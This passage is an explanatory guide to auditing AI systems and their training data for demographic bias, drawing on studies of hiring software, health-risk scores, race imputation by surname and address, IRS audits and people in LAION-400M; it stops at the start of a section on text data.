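# Auditing training data and model outputs for demographic bias

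## What a bias audit is and how to frame its question

A bias audit is a systematic check of whether an AI system treats people differently by race, sex, age or a similar characteristic. It often also checks whether the data behind the system explains the difference. In a recent example, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes records from pymetrics, a company whose software screened job applicants for 156 mostly large employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between 2018 and 2022. Overall, the software recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants, a gap small enough to pass the usual US test for discrimination in hiring. But when the test was applied to each position separately, 10.62% of positions failed it for Black applicants, and those positions had received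 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants.

Applicants assessed by pymetrics play a set of short online games that measure traits such as processing speed and appetite for risk. The *training data* is the set of examples a model learns from. For each position, pymetrics used the game results of at least 50 current employees in that role as examples of people to recommend, and random profiles from its database as examples of people to turn down. The *output* is what the model returns for a new case, here a score between 0 and 1 that becomes "recommend" above 0.5. A *sensitive attribute* is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age, religion or disability, for which people may be treated unfairly; if a law names it, it is a *protected attribute*. A *group* is the set of people who share one value of the attribute, such as women or Black applicants. A group's *selection rate* is the share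 of its members who receive the favourable decision, which is 52.5% for Black applicants in the example above. Its *impact ratio* is that rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group, which is 0.90 for Black applicants. The US four-fifths rule treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

### Three questions under one name

*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) notes that people commonly use the word "audit" for any empirical study of an algorithm, even when the studies measure quite different things. When auditing for demographic bias, it helps to separate three questions: who is in the training data, how the model treats each group, and whether the make-up of the data explains that treatment.

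For pymetrics, an auditor would answer the question about the data by counting how many employees of each race and sex were used as examples, and the question about treatment by comparing selection rates across those groups. Linking the two takes further work, such as retraining a model on a different mix of employees and checking whether the gap in selection rates changes.

The selection rates that Bommasani and colleagues report measure only how a model treats applicants. They can't establish whether training on a mostly White workforce made the model favour White applicants, though it may have. The makeup of the training data also can't establish how a model treats a group, because a model can learn from many people in that group and still treat them unfairly.

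### Unequal treatment and adverse impact

Unequal treatment means that the system would decide differently about the same applicant if only a sensitive attribute, such as race, were changed. Adverse impact means that a group has a substantially lower selection rate under a rule that does not mention the group. The standard example is a minimum height for a job, which applies equally to everyone but excludes far more women than men.

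The pymetrics study found adverse impact, even though the models scored results from games that do not overtly carry demographic information and the company aimed to remove bias from each model it built. The gaps probably arose through proxies, which are features that carry information about a sensitive attribute without naming it. Surnames and postcodes are obvious proxies, and some pattern of play may be a subtler one.

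An auditor has to know whether the question is about adverse impact or unequal treatment, because the two need different evidence. Outcomes by group are enough to show adverse impact, but showing unequal treatment requires a way to hold a person's other characteristics fixed. The legal standing of adverse impact is also less settled than it was, because a 2025 US executive order put liability for it under scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues could not say how that would affect employment law.

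### Real records and constructed cases

An observational audit uses records of real decisions. The pymetrics study is an example, and because its applicants and rejections were real, the researchers could estimate the harm. If Black and Asian applicants to the positions with adverse impact had been selected at the rate of the most-selected group, another 11,513 Black applications and 29,320 Asian ones would have been recommended. The drawback is that groups in real records differ in many ways, so researchers cannot tell from a gap in selection rates which differences caused it.

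An experimental audit constructs cases that differ only in a signal of group membership and compares the responses. If the responses differ, the signal caused the difference. This supports a stronger but narrower claim about cause, and a name-swapping experiment would have missed the problem with the pymetrics models. Changing the name on an application doesn't change the game results, so the score stays the same.

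Experiments of this kind are much older than AI. *AI Auditing*, a set of university course slides by Head and Metaxa, traces them to the 1940s, when activists visited housing providers to see whether people of colour got equal service. Britain and the United States outlawed housing discrimination in the 1960s, and teams of testers from different backgrounds then applied in person for homes and jobs to see who succeeded. In-person testing is slow, and two testers are never quite alike, so researchers turned to the correspondence test, which submits written applications that are identical except for a signal such as the name.

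In the best-known example, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered about 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with résumés under names chosen from birth records. White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. Lahey tested age the same way, with résumés from women between 35 and 62, and found that younger applicants were 42 to 46% more likely to be offered an interview. In the largest such test of US employers, researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 big companies and estimated that employers discriminated against distinctively Black names for 7% of positions. All these tests deceive people who never agreed to take part. According to *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023), social scientists generally accept this deception because they judge the risk to participants minimal, and courts have deemed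 the classic studies legal.

Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, applied the method to software. A search for her own name had brought up an advertisement suggesting an arrest record, although the advertiser held no such record under that name. Sweeney assembled 63 first names given mostly to Black or mostly to White babies, nearly all of them from earlier studies, including Bertrand and Mullainathan's. She then found 2,184 full names of real people with these first names and searched for each one on google.com and reuters.com in the autumn of 2012. On Reuters, 60% of advertisements from Instant Checkmate, a seller of public records, contained the word "arrest" when the name was Black-identifying, against 48% when it was White-identifying. On Google, 92% of the company's advertisements for Black-identifying names suggested an arrest, against 80% for White-identifying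 names.

Sweeney could not tell why this happened. Google let an advertiser supply several texts for the same name, showed them equally often at first, and then favoured whichever text drew more clicks. Instant Checkmate maintained that it had assigned its texts by last name, regardless of first name. The pattern may have come from the public's clicks if that is true, or from the advertiser if it is not.

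### Choices to fix before touching the data

The same pymetrics records pass the four-fifths rule when pooled across positions but fail it in one position out of ten. An auditor who decides how to count after seeing both results can choose the result, so auditors should write down the choices below before the analysis starts.

The first step in framing an audit question is to specify which decision is being audited. For example, pymetrics recommended candidates, but its clients decided whom to interview and hire, and each of those decisions would need its own audit. Some clients also split the favourable result into "recommend" and "highly recommend". A yes-or-no analysis would not show whether demographic groups differed in which of the two they received.

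Sweeney's counts show how much can hang on this. The 92% and 80% describe the wording of an advertisement once one had appeared. But on Google, 835 searches for Black-identifying names brought up 366 Instant Checkmate advertisements, and 1,349 searches for White-identifying names brought up only 66. That is roughly 44 per hundred searches against 5. Anyone who had taken the appearance of an arrest advertisement as the decision would have reported a far larger gap from the same searches. (The people behind the White-identifying names tended to be more prominent online, which may account for part of it.)

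The next choice is the unit of analysis, which can be one job, one employer, or everything a vendor's software touches. Suppose a system recommends 80 of 100 Black applicants and 40 of 100 White applicants for warehouse jobs, and does the reverse for finance jobs. Pooled, both groups have a selection rate of 60% and the impact ratio is 1. Within each kind of job, the ratio is 0.5. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a plain-language account by the pymetrics researchers, uses the same pair of jobs to explain how pooling hid the gaps. An earlier analysis by pymetrics staff had pooled all applications and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny. US guidelines apply the test job by job, which favors the newer study's approach.

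An audit's result also depends on whether it counts people or applications. In the pymetrics study, 25.87% of applications from Black applicants went to positions with adverse impact, but 30.70% of Black applicants sent at least one application to such a position. Even Stanford HAI's account gives the 26% as a share of applicants.

Which groups an audit can compare depends partly on what the records contain. Only 40.2% of pymetrics applicants reported their race, and they chose from US government categories even though the most common city in the data was London. Checking one attribute at a time can also hide a problem that affects people with a particular combination of attributes. Head and Metaxa cite Buolamwini and Gebru's finding that commercial face-analysis systems worked less well on darker-skinned, more feminine faces. An average over all women or all darker-skinned people would understate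 that problem.

The audit question also needs a standard of comparison, because a share can't be judged too high or too low without one. If an image generator shows women in 30% of its pictures of chief executives, that is too few when the standard is equal shares, but it might be about right, or even too many, when the standard is the share of women among actual chief executives.

In hiring, the usual standard is to compare hires with the pool of applicants. This is fair to an employer, who cannot hire people who never applied, but it misses whatever kept them from applying. Comparing hires with the local population includes those effects, but it doesn't separate the employer's conduct from everything else that shapes who applies. Equal shares make most sense where no outside fact determines the right proportion, as with invented characters in a story.

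### The target, and an algorithm that predicted cost

The target, the quantity the model learns to predict, is also a choice, but it is easy to overlook because the developer has usually made it already. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed how much damage a reasonable-looking target can do.

US health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra nursing attention and appointments. At the hospital in the study, a risk score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the programme. A score above the 55th percentile prompted the patient's doctor to consider the programme. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical cost in the coming year.

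The researchers had scores, bills and medical records for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients, and asked whether a given score meant the same thing for both groups. Write R for the score and Y for the outcome of interest. Their condition for the absence of bias is

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White],

which means that Black and White patients with equal scores have equal outcomes on average. With cost as Y, the equation roughly holds: in the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. With illness as Y, it fails. At the 97th percentile Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The two results fit together because Black patients with the same number of conditions generated $1,801 a year less in costs, for reasons that probably include poorer access to care and lower trust in doctors. An accurate forecast of cost therefore understates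 how ill they are.

The standard of comparison also matters. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile and about 12% of the whole sample. An auditor who compared those two shares would have concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients.

That 17.7% is the starting point of the study's most quoted result, a simulated rise to 46.5%. The researchers began with the group above the 97th percentile. They compared a White patient above that threshold with a Black patient below it, and if the White patient had fewer chronic conditions, the Black patient replaced the White patient in the group. They repeated this until the patients at the threshold were equally ill, at which point 46.5% of the group was Black.

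Both numbers are the Black share of the patients whom the score selected automatically. A Black patient's chance of being selected was far lower. Only 3% of all patients cleared the threshold, and the sample's totals imply that between 4 and 5 in every hundred Black patients did. The 46.5% came from swaps that relied on the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a model has to predict. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models in a separate experiment, changing only the target, they got much smaller shares.

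| Patients | Black share | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 11.9% | Count of patient-years |
| Above the 97th percentile, original algorithm | 17.7% | Count |
| The same group after the swaps | 46.5% | Simulation |
| Highest-risk group, new model predicting total cost | 14.1% | Retraining |
| Highest-risk group, new model predicting avoidable cost | 21.0% | Retraining |
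| Highest-risk group, new model predicting chronic conditions | 26.7% | Retraining |
| Patients actually enrolled | 19.2% | Count, after doctors' decisions |

The retraining rows are best for judging a change of target because the models they compare used the same patients and inputs. Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. A count of who was in the training data would have missed this difference because it would have been the same for all three models.

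Later summaries blur this, partly because the study's abstract refers to raising "the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help". *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* describes Black patients receiving support "from 17.7% to 46.5%", as if those figures were their chances of getting it. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) attributes the whole rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need.

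Their larger argument holds despite the mistake. They warn that an audit that begins after an institution has chosen its objective may certify an unequal policy, and the health-care algorithm would have passed an audit against its own target. Fixing it took fairly little work. The manufacturer confirmed the problem on its national data of 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost. The excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at equal scores fell by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

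The pymetrics models raise the same issue. They learned to pick out people who play the games like current staff chosen by the employer, but playing like those staff doesn't obviously mean being good at the job. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether it does.

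## Finding out which group each person belongs to

An auditor can't compare selection rates by race without knowing each person's race, and records often omit it. Fewer than half of the pymetrics applicants reported theirs. US lenders generally may not ask borrowers about race, except on mortgage applications, yet the law forbids them to discriminate by race. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which checks that lenders comply, has therefore estimated race from surnames and addresses. Its paper *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes the method.

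### Self-reported and perceived labels

A group label can be self-reported, or it can be a *perceived label*, which an observer or a classifier assigns. US federal guidelines prefer self-report. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez (2026), in *Imputing Race*, note that self-report has the practical advantage of relying on one person's answer, whereas observers may disagree. US census takers recorded the race they perceived until 1950, and people could first report their own in 1960, when the census went out by mail.

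Many administrative records still give an official's impression of a person's race. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez review research suggesting that mortgage lenders contradict an applicant's own description more often when lender and applicant are of different races, and that some highway patrol officers misreported drivers' race to hide bias. An auditor who trusted those records would be measuring bias with labels that the officers had misreported to hide it.

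Perceived race is often a better label than self-reported race for a test of unequal treatment, because an employer who turns away Black applicants acts on the race they appear to have. Self-report is also impossible for the people in an image generator's pictures, since they don't exist. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, sent each generated portrait to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and told it to answer White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other. Classifiers can label far more pictures than human annotators can, which matters for web-scale collections such as LAION-400M. But a classifier tends to repeat its mistakes on similar pictures, whereas disagreement among annotators shows which pictures are hard to label.

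| Source of the label | Missing data | Error | Privacy and consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Often large, because people may decline | The categories on offer may not fit | The person knows and can refuse |
| Administrative records | Small if the form requires an entry | An official may have guessed | The person gave the information for another purpose |
| Human annotators | Anyone without a usable picture or recording | Annotators disagree | Strangers judge people who never agreed to it |
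| Classifier | The same | Systematic, and hard to notice | The same, for millions of people at once |
| Surname and address | Rare names and addresses that software can't locate | Large for some groups | Nobody asks the person, and the auditor needs names and home addresses |

Whether people report their race is correlated with their economic outcomes, so missing answers matter more than they would if they were random. Researchers can sometimes fill in missing answers by linking datasets. For example, they have matched bank records to voter files and credit scores to mortgage data. Linking recovers self-reported labels without asking anyone again, but it raises a problem of consent, because people who gave their race when registering to vote did not agree to its use in a study of their bank accounts.

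### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) is a widely used way to estimate race in US records that contain names and addresses. In *Using the Census Bureau's Surname List to Improve Estimates of Race/Ethnicity* (2009), Elliott, Morrison and colleagues developed it for health plans and checked it on 1,921,133 members of one plan. BISG gives each person a probability for each group, and the probabilities add up to 1.

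The method starts from the surname and then corrects for where the person lives. For surname s and place g, Bayes' rule gives the probability that someone belongs to group r:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to group r, and it comes from a census list of surnames. P(g | r) is the share of group r's members nationwide who live in place g, and it comes from census population counts. The sum runs over all the groups.

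The CFPB works through the case of someone called Smith who lives in California:

| Group | Share of all Smiths | Share of the group living in California | Product | Probability for this Smith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 73.35% | 7.91% | 5.80% | 72.00% |
| Black | 22.22% | 6.03% | 1.34% | 16.61% |
| Hispanic | 1.56% | 27.76% | 0.43% | 5.37% |
| Multiracial | 1.63% | 17.52% | 0.29% | 3.54% |
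| Asian/Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 33.35% | 0.13% | 1.65% |
| American Indian/Alaska Native | 0.85% | 7.86% | 0.07% | 0.83% |

The products add up to 8.06%, so the chance that Smith is Black is 1.34 divided by 8.06, or about 16.6%. The surname alone gave 22.2%. The address lowers the chance because only 6% of Black adults live in California, compared with 12% of all adults. The chance that Smith is Hispanic more than triples because Hispanic adults are more likely than adults overall to live in California.

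A whole state is too large an area for practical use. The CFPB uses the census block group, which typically has 600 to 3,000 residents, when it can locate the exact address. Some surnames are also more informative than Smith. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), which concerns LinkedIn members, gives someone named Diaz in zip code 90403 an 81% probability of being Hispanic.

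The multiplication is valid only if surname and address are unrelated within each group. They are related within the census category "Asian", which combines people of Indian, Chinese, Vietnamese and other origins who have different surnames and live in different places. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that Asian Americans named Gupta are more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (Greengard and Gelman, 2023) corrects for such patterns with voter files, which show where people with each surname live.

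The CFPB tested BISG on mortgage applications that included reported race. In randomly chosen pairs of one Black and one non-Black applicant, the Black applicant had the higher estimated probability of being Black 95% of the time. The estimates were close to useless for American Indian applicants, where their correlation with reported race was 0.06. The CFPB also had to drop 12% of the 216,798 applications, nearly all because the surname was not on the census list.

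Those losses don't fall evenly across groups. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that the lists omit many minority surnames because they are rare. The Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* has 156,621 surnames and now also includes 53,615 first names, but it still excludes any name held by fewer than 100 people.

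### How random errors shrink a gap

Suppose a company selects 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and each group has 1,000 applicants. The true gap is 20 points. If 10% of the group labels are wrong at random, 100 members of each group carry the other group's label. The people labelled A then include 900 members of A, of whom 540 are selected, and 100 members of B, of whom 40 are selected. Their selection rate is 58%. The same calculation gives 42% for the people labelled B, so the measured gap is 16 points.

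Labelling errors distort the measured gap more when one group is small. With the same selection rates and 10% error, but a pool of 1,800 As and 200 Bs, the errors move 180 As into group B and only 20 Bs out of it. Half of the 360 people labelled B are then really As. The selection rate is 50% for people labelled B and 59.8% for people labelled A, so the gap appears to be about 10 points. The true impact ratio is 0.67, but the ratio calculated from these labels is 0.84, so a system that fails the four-fifths rule would appear to pass it.

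Both results follow from one formula:

apparent gap = true gap × (a + b − 1)

Here a is the share of people labelled A who really are As, and b is the same share for B. With equal groups the multiplier is 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. With the small group it is 0.988 + 0.5 − 1, or about 0.49. An auditor who has both true and assigned labels for a sample can estimate a and b, then divide the apparent gap by the multiplier to recover the true gap. This works only if the errors are unrelated to the outcome, meaning that within each group the company selects mislabelled people as often as correctly labelled ones.

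### When the errors are related to the outcome

Errors in BISG are usually related to the outcome, because a person's address helps predict income as well as race. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, imagine two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The richer one has 70 members of an advantaged group and 30 of a disadvantaged group, and the poorer one has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one. The true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 points.

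An auditor who knows only people's addresses might assign each person to the most likely group. Everyone in the richer neighbourhood then counts as advantaged and everyone in the poorer one as disadvantaged, and the measured gap is 100 points. This exaggerates the true gap because the mislabelled people are exactly those whose outcomes were unusual for their own group.

The alternative is to count each person partly towards both groups. A resident of the richer neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of an advantaged person and 0.3 of a disadvantaged one. The weighted approval rate for group u is

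Σ P(u | Zᵢ) Yᵢ / Σ P(u | Zᵢ),

where Zᵢ is what the auditor knows about person i, such as the address, and Yᵢ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. This gives 70% and 30%, which are the true rates.

Weighting succeeds here because neighbours of different groups get the same treatment. If they don't, the weighted rate for group u is wrong by

−E[Cov(1{A = u}, Y | Z)] / P(A = u),

where A is the person's true group. The covariance measures how far group membership and approval still go together among people with the same address. Weighting can't detect that part of the gap, since it splits each neighbour's outcome between the groups in the same proportions.

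The table compares the two methods under three lending policies. The first is the one described above. In the second, also from Chen and colleagues, the lender favours the disadvantaged group by 10 percentage points within each neighbourhood. It approves 80% of the disadvantaged group and 70% of the advantaged group in the richer neighbourhood, and 30% and 20% respectively in the poorer one. In the third, the lender approves 60% of the advantaged group and 40% of the disadvantaged group in both neighbourhoods.

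| Lending policy | True gap | Gap with one assigned group | Gap with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood alone matters | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Neighbourhood matters, and the lender favours the disadvantaged group | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
| Group alone matters | 20 | 8 | 3.2 |

Assigning each person to one group and weighting each person by their group probabilities can each overstate or understate the gaps between groups. Chen and colleagues tried both methods on about 17 million real mortgage applications, using only the census tract to infer race. Assigning one group overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and weighting understated them. When they raised the probability needed for a label from 50% to 90%, the share of applicants left without a label rose from 6.5% to 63%, and the overstatement grew.

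Regulators had by then used BISG to support a $98 million fine against a car-loan company, and critics cited findings that it exaggerated racial gaps. The CFPB said that its own analyses used the probabilities directly, so cut-offs alone can't explain any exaggeration in those analyses. It had also found that an 80% cut-off would classify 8,314 mortgage applicants as Hispanic, when 11,073 had reported being Hispanic. Of those 8,314, 1,084 had not reported being Hispanic.

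Weighting can miss more than half of a gap. In North Carolina, where voters can report their race when they register, the shares of White and Black voters registered as Democrats differ by 54.6 percentage points. The weighted estimate of this difference was 24.1 points. McCartan and colleagues estimated 48.5 points with a correction called BIRDiE, which assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place.

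Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez tested BIRDiE and six other methods on 267,212 pandemic-relief loans to US businesses whose owners had reported their race. They compared how often each group borrowed from online lenders. BIRDiE came within a few points of the true gaps between White, Black and Hispanic owners, but it did worse on comparisons involving Asian owners. Asian owners' surnames often reveal a country of origin, which may itself affect whether they borrow from online lenders.

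For the other six methods, the researchers assigned each owner to the most likely group. Three of these methods, including BISG, got the direction of the Hispanic–Asian gap wrong. A version of BISG that adds first names labelled individuals most accurately overall, but it came last of the seven on the Black–Hispanic and Hispanic–White gaps. An auditor should therefore test a method on the gap in question, using a sample with self-reported race, rather than choose it for the accuracy of its labels.

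*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) avoids choosing among such assumptions by calculating every gap that fits the data. Under the second lending policy, an auditor would see 73 approvals in the richer neighbourhood and 27 in the poorer one, but not which group the approved applicants belonged to. Anywhere from 3 to 57 of the 100 disadvantaged applicants could have been approved, so the gap could be anything from 94 percentage points against that group to 14 in its favour.

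### Race and tax audits in the United States

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, does not collect taxpayers' race or use it to decide whose return to audit. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) therefore estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and census block group. They estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, using about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits.

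The range comes from two estimates. One is the weighted gap, which is too low if Black taxpayers face more audits than other taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black. The other is the slope of a straight line fitted to audit rates against that probability. The slope is too high if, among taxpayers of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability face more audits. When both conditions hold, the true gap lies between the two estimates.

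The lending example shows why the conditions matter. Under the third policy, approval rates in the two neighbourhoods are 54% and 46%, and the probability of belonging to the advantaged group differs by 0.4. The slope is 8 / 0.4 = 20 points, which equals the true gap. Under the second policy, the slope is 115 points and the weighted gap is 18.4 points, so the true gap of 10 points lies outside the range between them.

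Elzayn and colleagues matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records with self-reported race and found that both conditions held. The weighted estimate was that the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The slope estimate of the gap was 1.34 points. North Carolina may not represent the country, but the results were similar when the researchers reweighted the sample to match the US population and when they used voter records from six other states. The bounds of Kallus, Mao and Zhou would not have shown even which group the IRS audited more.

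Confidence intervals for such gaps often treat the race probabilities as exact. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (Lu et al., 2024) shows how to account for the uncertainty in those probabilities. Doing so made the tax-audit estimates only slightly less precise, so the main doubt is whether the two conditions hold.

Most of the gap was among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers. Among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. The choice of target explained much of this difference, as it did with the health-care algorithm that predicted cost. The IRS's main programme for auditing these claimants looks for wrongly claimed credits rather than all unpaid tax, and claimants who hide large business incomes are disproportionately not Black. When the researchers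 simulated a system that looked for the most unpaid tax of any kind, it selected Black claimants at a lower rate than others.

### Whether auditors should assign labels at all

An auditor who infers race or gender assigns people an identity they did not choose and might reject. Racial categories vary from country to country and have no scientific definition, so a classifier's output can make a local convention look like a fact about a person's face. A gender classifier that offers only "man" and "woman" has no correct label for a nonbinary person. People who declined to state their race may also object to having it estimated. The file of estimated labels can leak, or someone can use it to discriminate.

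Auditors reply that the lack of labels also does harm. The Urban Institute's *Ethics and Empathy in Using Imputation to Disaggregate Data for Racial Equity* (2021) gives the example of US credit bureau data, which don't include race. The omission has held back research on how credit scores affect racial gaps in home ownership and made the use of credit checks in hiring harder to challenge.

Mucher and colleagues accept that people assign racial categories somewhat arbitrarily, but use the categories because they are politically and socially important in the United States. They also argue that the US constitutional ban on racial classification applies only to classifying people to distribute benefits or burdens, not to classifying them to investigate discrimination.

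That reply is strongest for generated pictures, which depict nobody. It is weaker for photographs of real people, because a good purpose doesn't correct a wrong label or replace missing consent. Auditors can still limit the harm by describing labels as perceived, keeping them from anyone who makes decisions about the people concerned, and using probabilities instead of assigning each person a label. In the tax study, Treasury economists handled the names and matched the voter records in a separate secure environment, and the other researchers saw only anonymized results.

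Privacy protection can make an audit less accurate. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of models that predict reoffending and health-care coverage, and found that removing personal details or making them less precise could sharply increase the error in the measured gaps between groups.

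## Counting who appears in the training data

The pymetrics models learned from as few as 50 employees per position, so an auditor could list them all by hand. Models that produce text or pictures learn from millions of web pages, and nobody recorded the race or sex of the people who appear there, so an auditor has to find and label those people before counting them.

### Labelling everyone in LAION-400M

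LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million web pictures, each with a caption taken from its web page. Researchers have used it to train open versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the people in the whole collection, whereas earlier audits had covered only parts of it. LAION distributes links rather than pictures, and some links no longer worked, so they used the 90.7% of pictures they could still download in September 2022.

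The researchers began with YOLO11, a program that draws a box around each person in a picture. They accepted boxes with confidence as low as 25%, because they could discard false detections later but could not recover people the program had missed. An annotator checked 200 pictures and found that the boxes were right in 82.5% of them. Another 10% had a box around something that wasn't a person, and 7.5% had a person without a box. The researchers also tested the program on two datasets with demographic labels. It detected men slightly more often than women in one and slightly less often in the other, so it probably doesn't favour either.

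Next they dropped every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because below that size software no longer reliably matched human judgements of gender. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million pictures.

There were too many people for annotators to label, so the researchers trained a classifier. To get training examples for gender, they showed 3 million boxes to three vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Each model labeled each box male, female, both, or unclear. The researchers kept a box only if all three models agreed, except that they accepted two out of three for some of the "both" examples, which were scarce. They ended up with 100,000 examples, 25,000 for each label.

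For race, they also checked the caption. A box became a South Asian example only if the caption contained a word such as "India" and all three models labeled the person South Asian. They tried a million boxes for each of seven categories. For the Black category, 33.5% passed, but for the Latino category only 2.7% did. The classifier therefore learned "Latino" from the few people all three models labeled Latino, and it may do badly on others whom a person would describe that way.

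On examples held back from training, the classifiers were right 97% of the time for gender and 87% for race. But those examples had passed the same agreement rule, so they were easier to classify than an average box. A better test is the comparison with two human annotators, who labelled 648 pictures.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

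Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two labellers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose two labellers each call 80% of faces White and 20% Black. If they guessed at random in those proportions, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of faces. If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

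For race, kappa averaged 0.638 between the classifier and the humans and was 0.654 between the two humans, so the classifier agrees with a person about as well as another person does. We can't expect more of a perceived label, but there was still a lot of disagreement, mostly among the White, Latino and Middle Eastern labels and between East Asian and Southeast Asian. For gender, the classifier and the humans never disagreed about male versus female, only about whether a picture was unclear or showed both.

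The counts for small groups are less reliable than the kappa suggests, because the 648 pictures were spread across the groups, whereas the full collection is lopsided. About 56 million boxes are labelled White. If the classifier had also mislabelled White people as Latino, even in a number equal to just 1% of those boxes, the Latino count would include about 560,000 White people.

### What the counts show

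About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. The classifier labelled about 28% of boxes White, roughly four times as many as Black, the next largest group. It marked more than half of the boxes as unclear on race, so White people make up more than half of those with a race label. Their true share is probably higher, because in testing the classifier marked White people as unclear more often than others. The researchers repeated the procedure on CC12M, a smaller web collection, and found a similar mix.

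Women are under-represented, since the world has about as many women as men. Whether White people are over-represented depends on the population used for comparison, such as that of the world or of English-speaking countries.

A head count also leaves out how the data depict people. For that, auditors measure *co-occurrence*, the appearance of two things in the same training example, such as a Black man in the picture and the word "thief" in the caption. The simplest measure is the relative change in a group's share:

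Δ = (group's share of examples with the word) / (group's share of all examples) − 1

If a group makes up 10% of all pictures and 15% of those with "thief" in the caption, Δ is +50%. Girrbach and colleagues calculated Δ for 63 crime-related words, leaving out pictures in which race or gender was mixed or unclear.

Another common measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a group g and a word w appear together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

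PMI(g, w) = log [ P(g, w) / (P(g) × P(w)) ]

P(g, w) divided by P(w) is the group's share of examples with the word, so the fraction in brackets equals 1 + Δ, and PMI is log(1 + Δ). When a group's share doubles, Δ is +100%, and when it halves, Δ is −50%, but the two PMI values are equally far from zero. The PMI values in the table are calculated from the published relative changes using natural logarithms.

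| Group in the picture | Relative change with crime words | PMI |
|---|---|---|
| Men | +57% | 0.45 |
| Middle Eastern | +206% | 1.12 |
| Black | +51% | 0.41 |
| Southeast Asian | +20% | 0.18 |
| Latino | +19% | 0.17 |
| South Asian | +13% | 0.12 |
| White | −22% | −0.25 |
| East Asian | −22% | −0.25 |

Small groups can show much larger percentage changes than big ones. A group with half of all pictures can't rise by more than 100%, while a group with 2% could rise fiftyfold. Shares must also add up to 100%, so a rise for some groups forces a fall for others. Despite the −22%, White people may still appear beside crime words more often than any other group, because the group is so large.

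The crime-word figures show that captions with these words accompany pictures of men, Black people and Middle Eastern people more often than those groups' overall shares would predict. They don't show that the people in the pictures committed crimes or were accused of them, because the caption describes the whole picture, and the person in it may be a detective, a victim or an actor. The word list also includes ambiguous words such as "battery", "warrant" and "conviction", so a picture of a man with a drill battery could count as an association between men and crime. An auditor who uses such a list should read a sample of the matching captions for each group and recalculate the result without the ambiguous words.

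The choice of measure can change which group seems worst off. Among captions with any emotional tone, 33% of those for pictures of men were negative, compared with 21% of those for pictures of women. But a hate-speech detector gave higher scores to captions of women, partly because its makers had designed it to detect hatred of women.

PMI can also produce associations that make no sense. Girrbach and colleagues used it to find topics linked to each group in machine-written descriptions of the people. One of the strongest topics for Black women was "volcanic eruption", which they could not explain. For Southeast Asians, they found the programming language Java, apparently because it shares its name with the island.

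### Counting words and dialects in text

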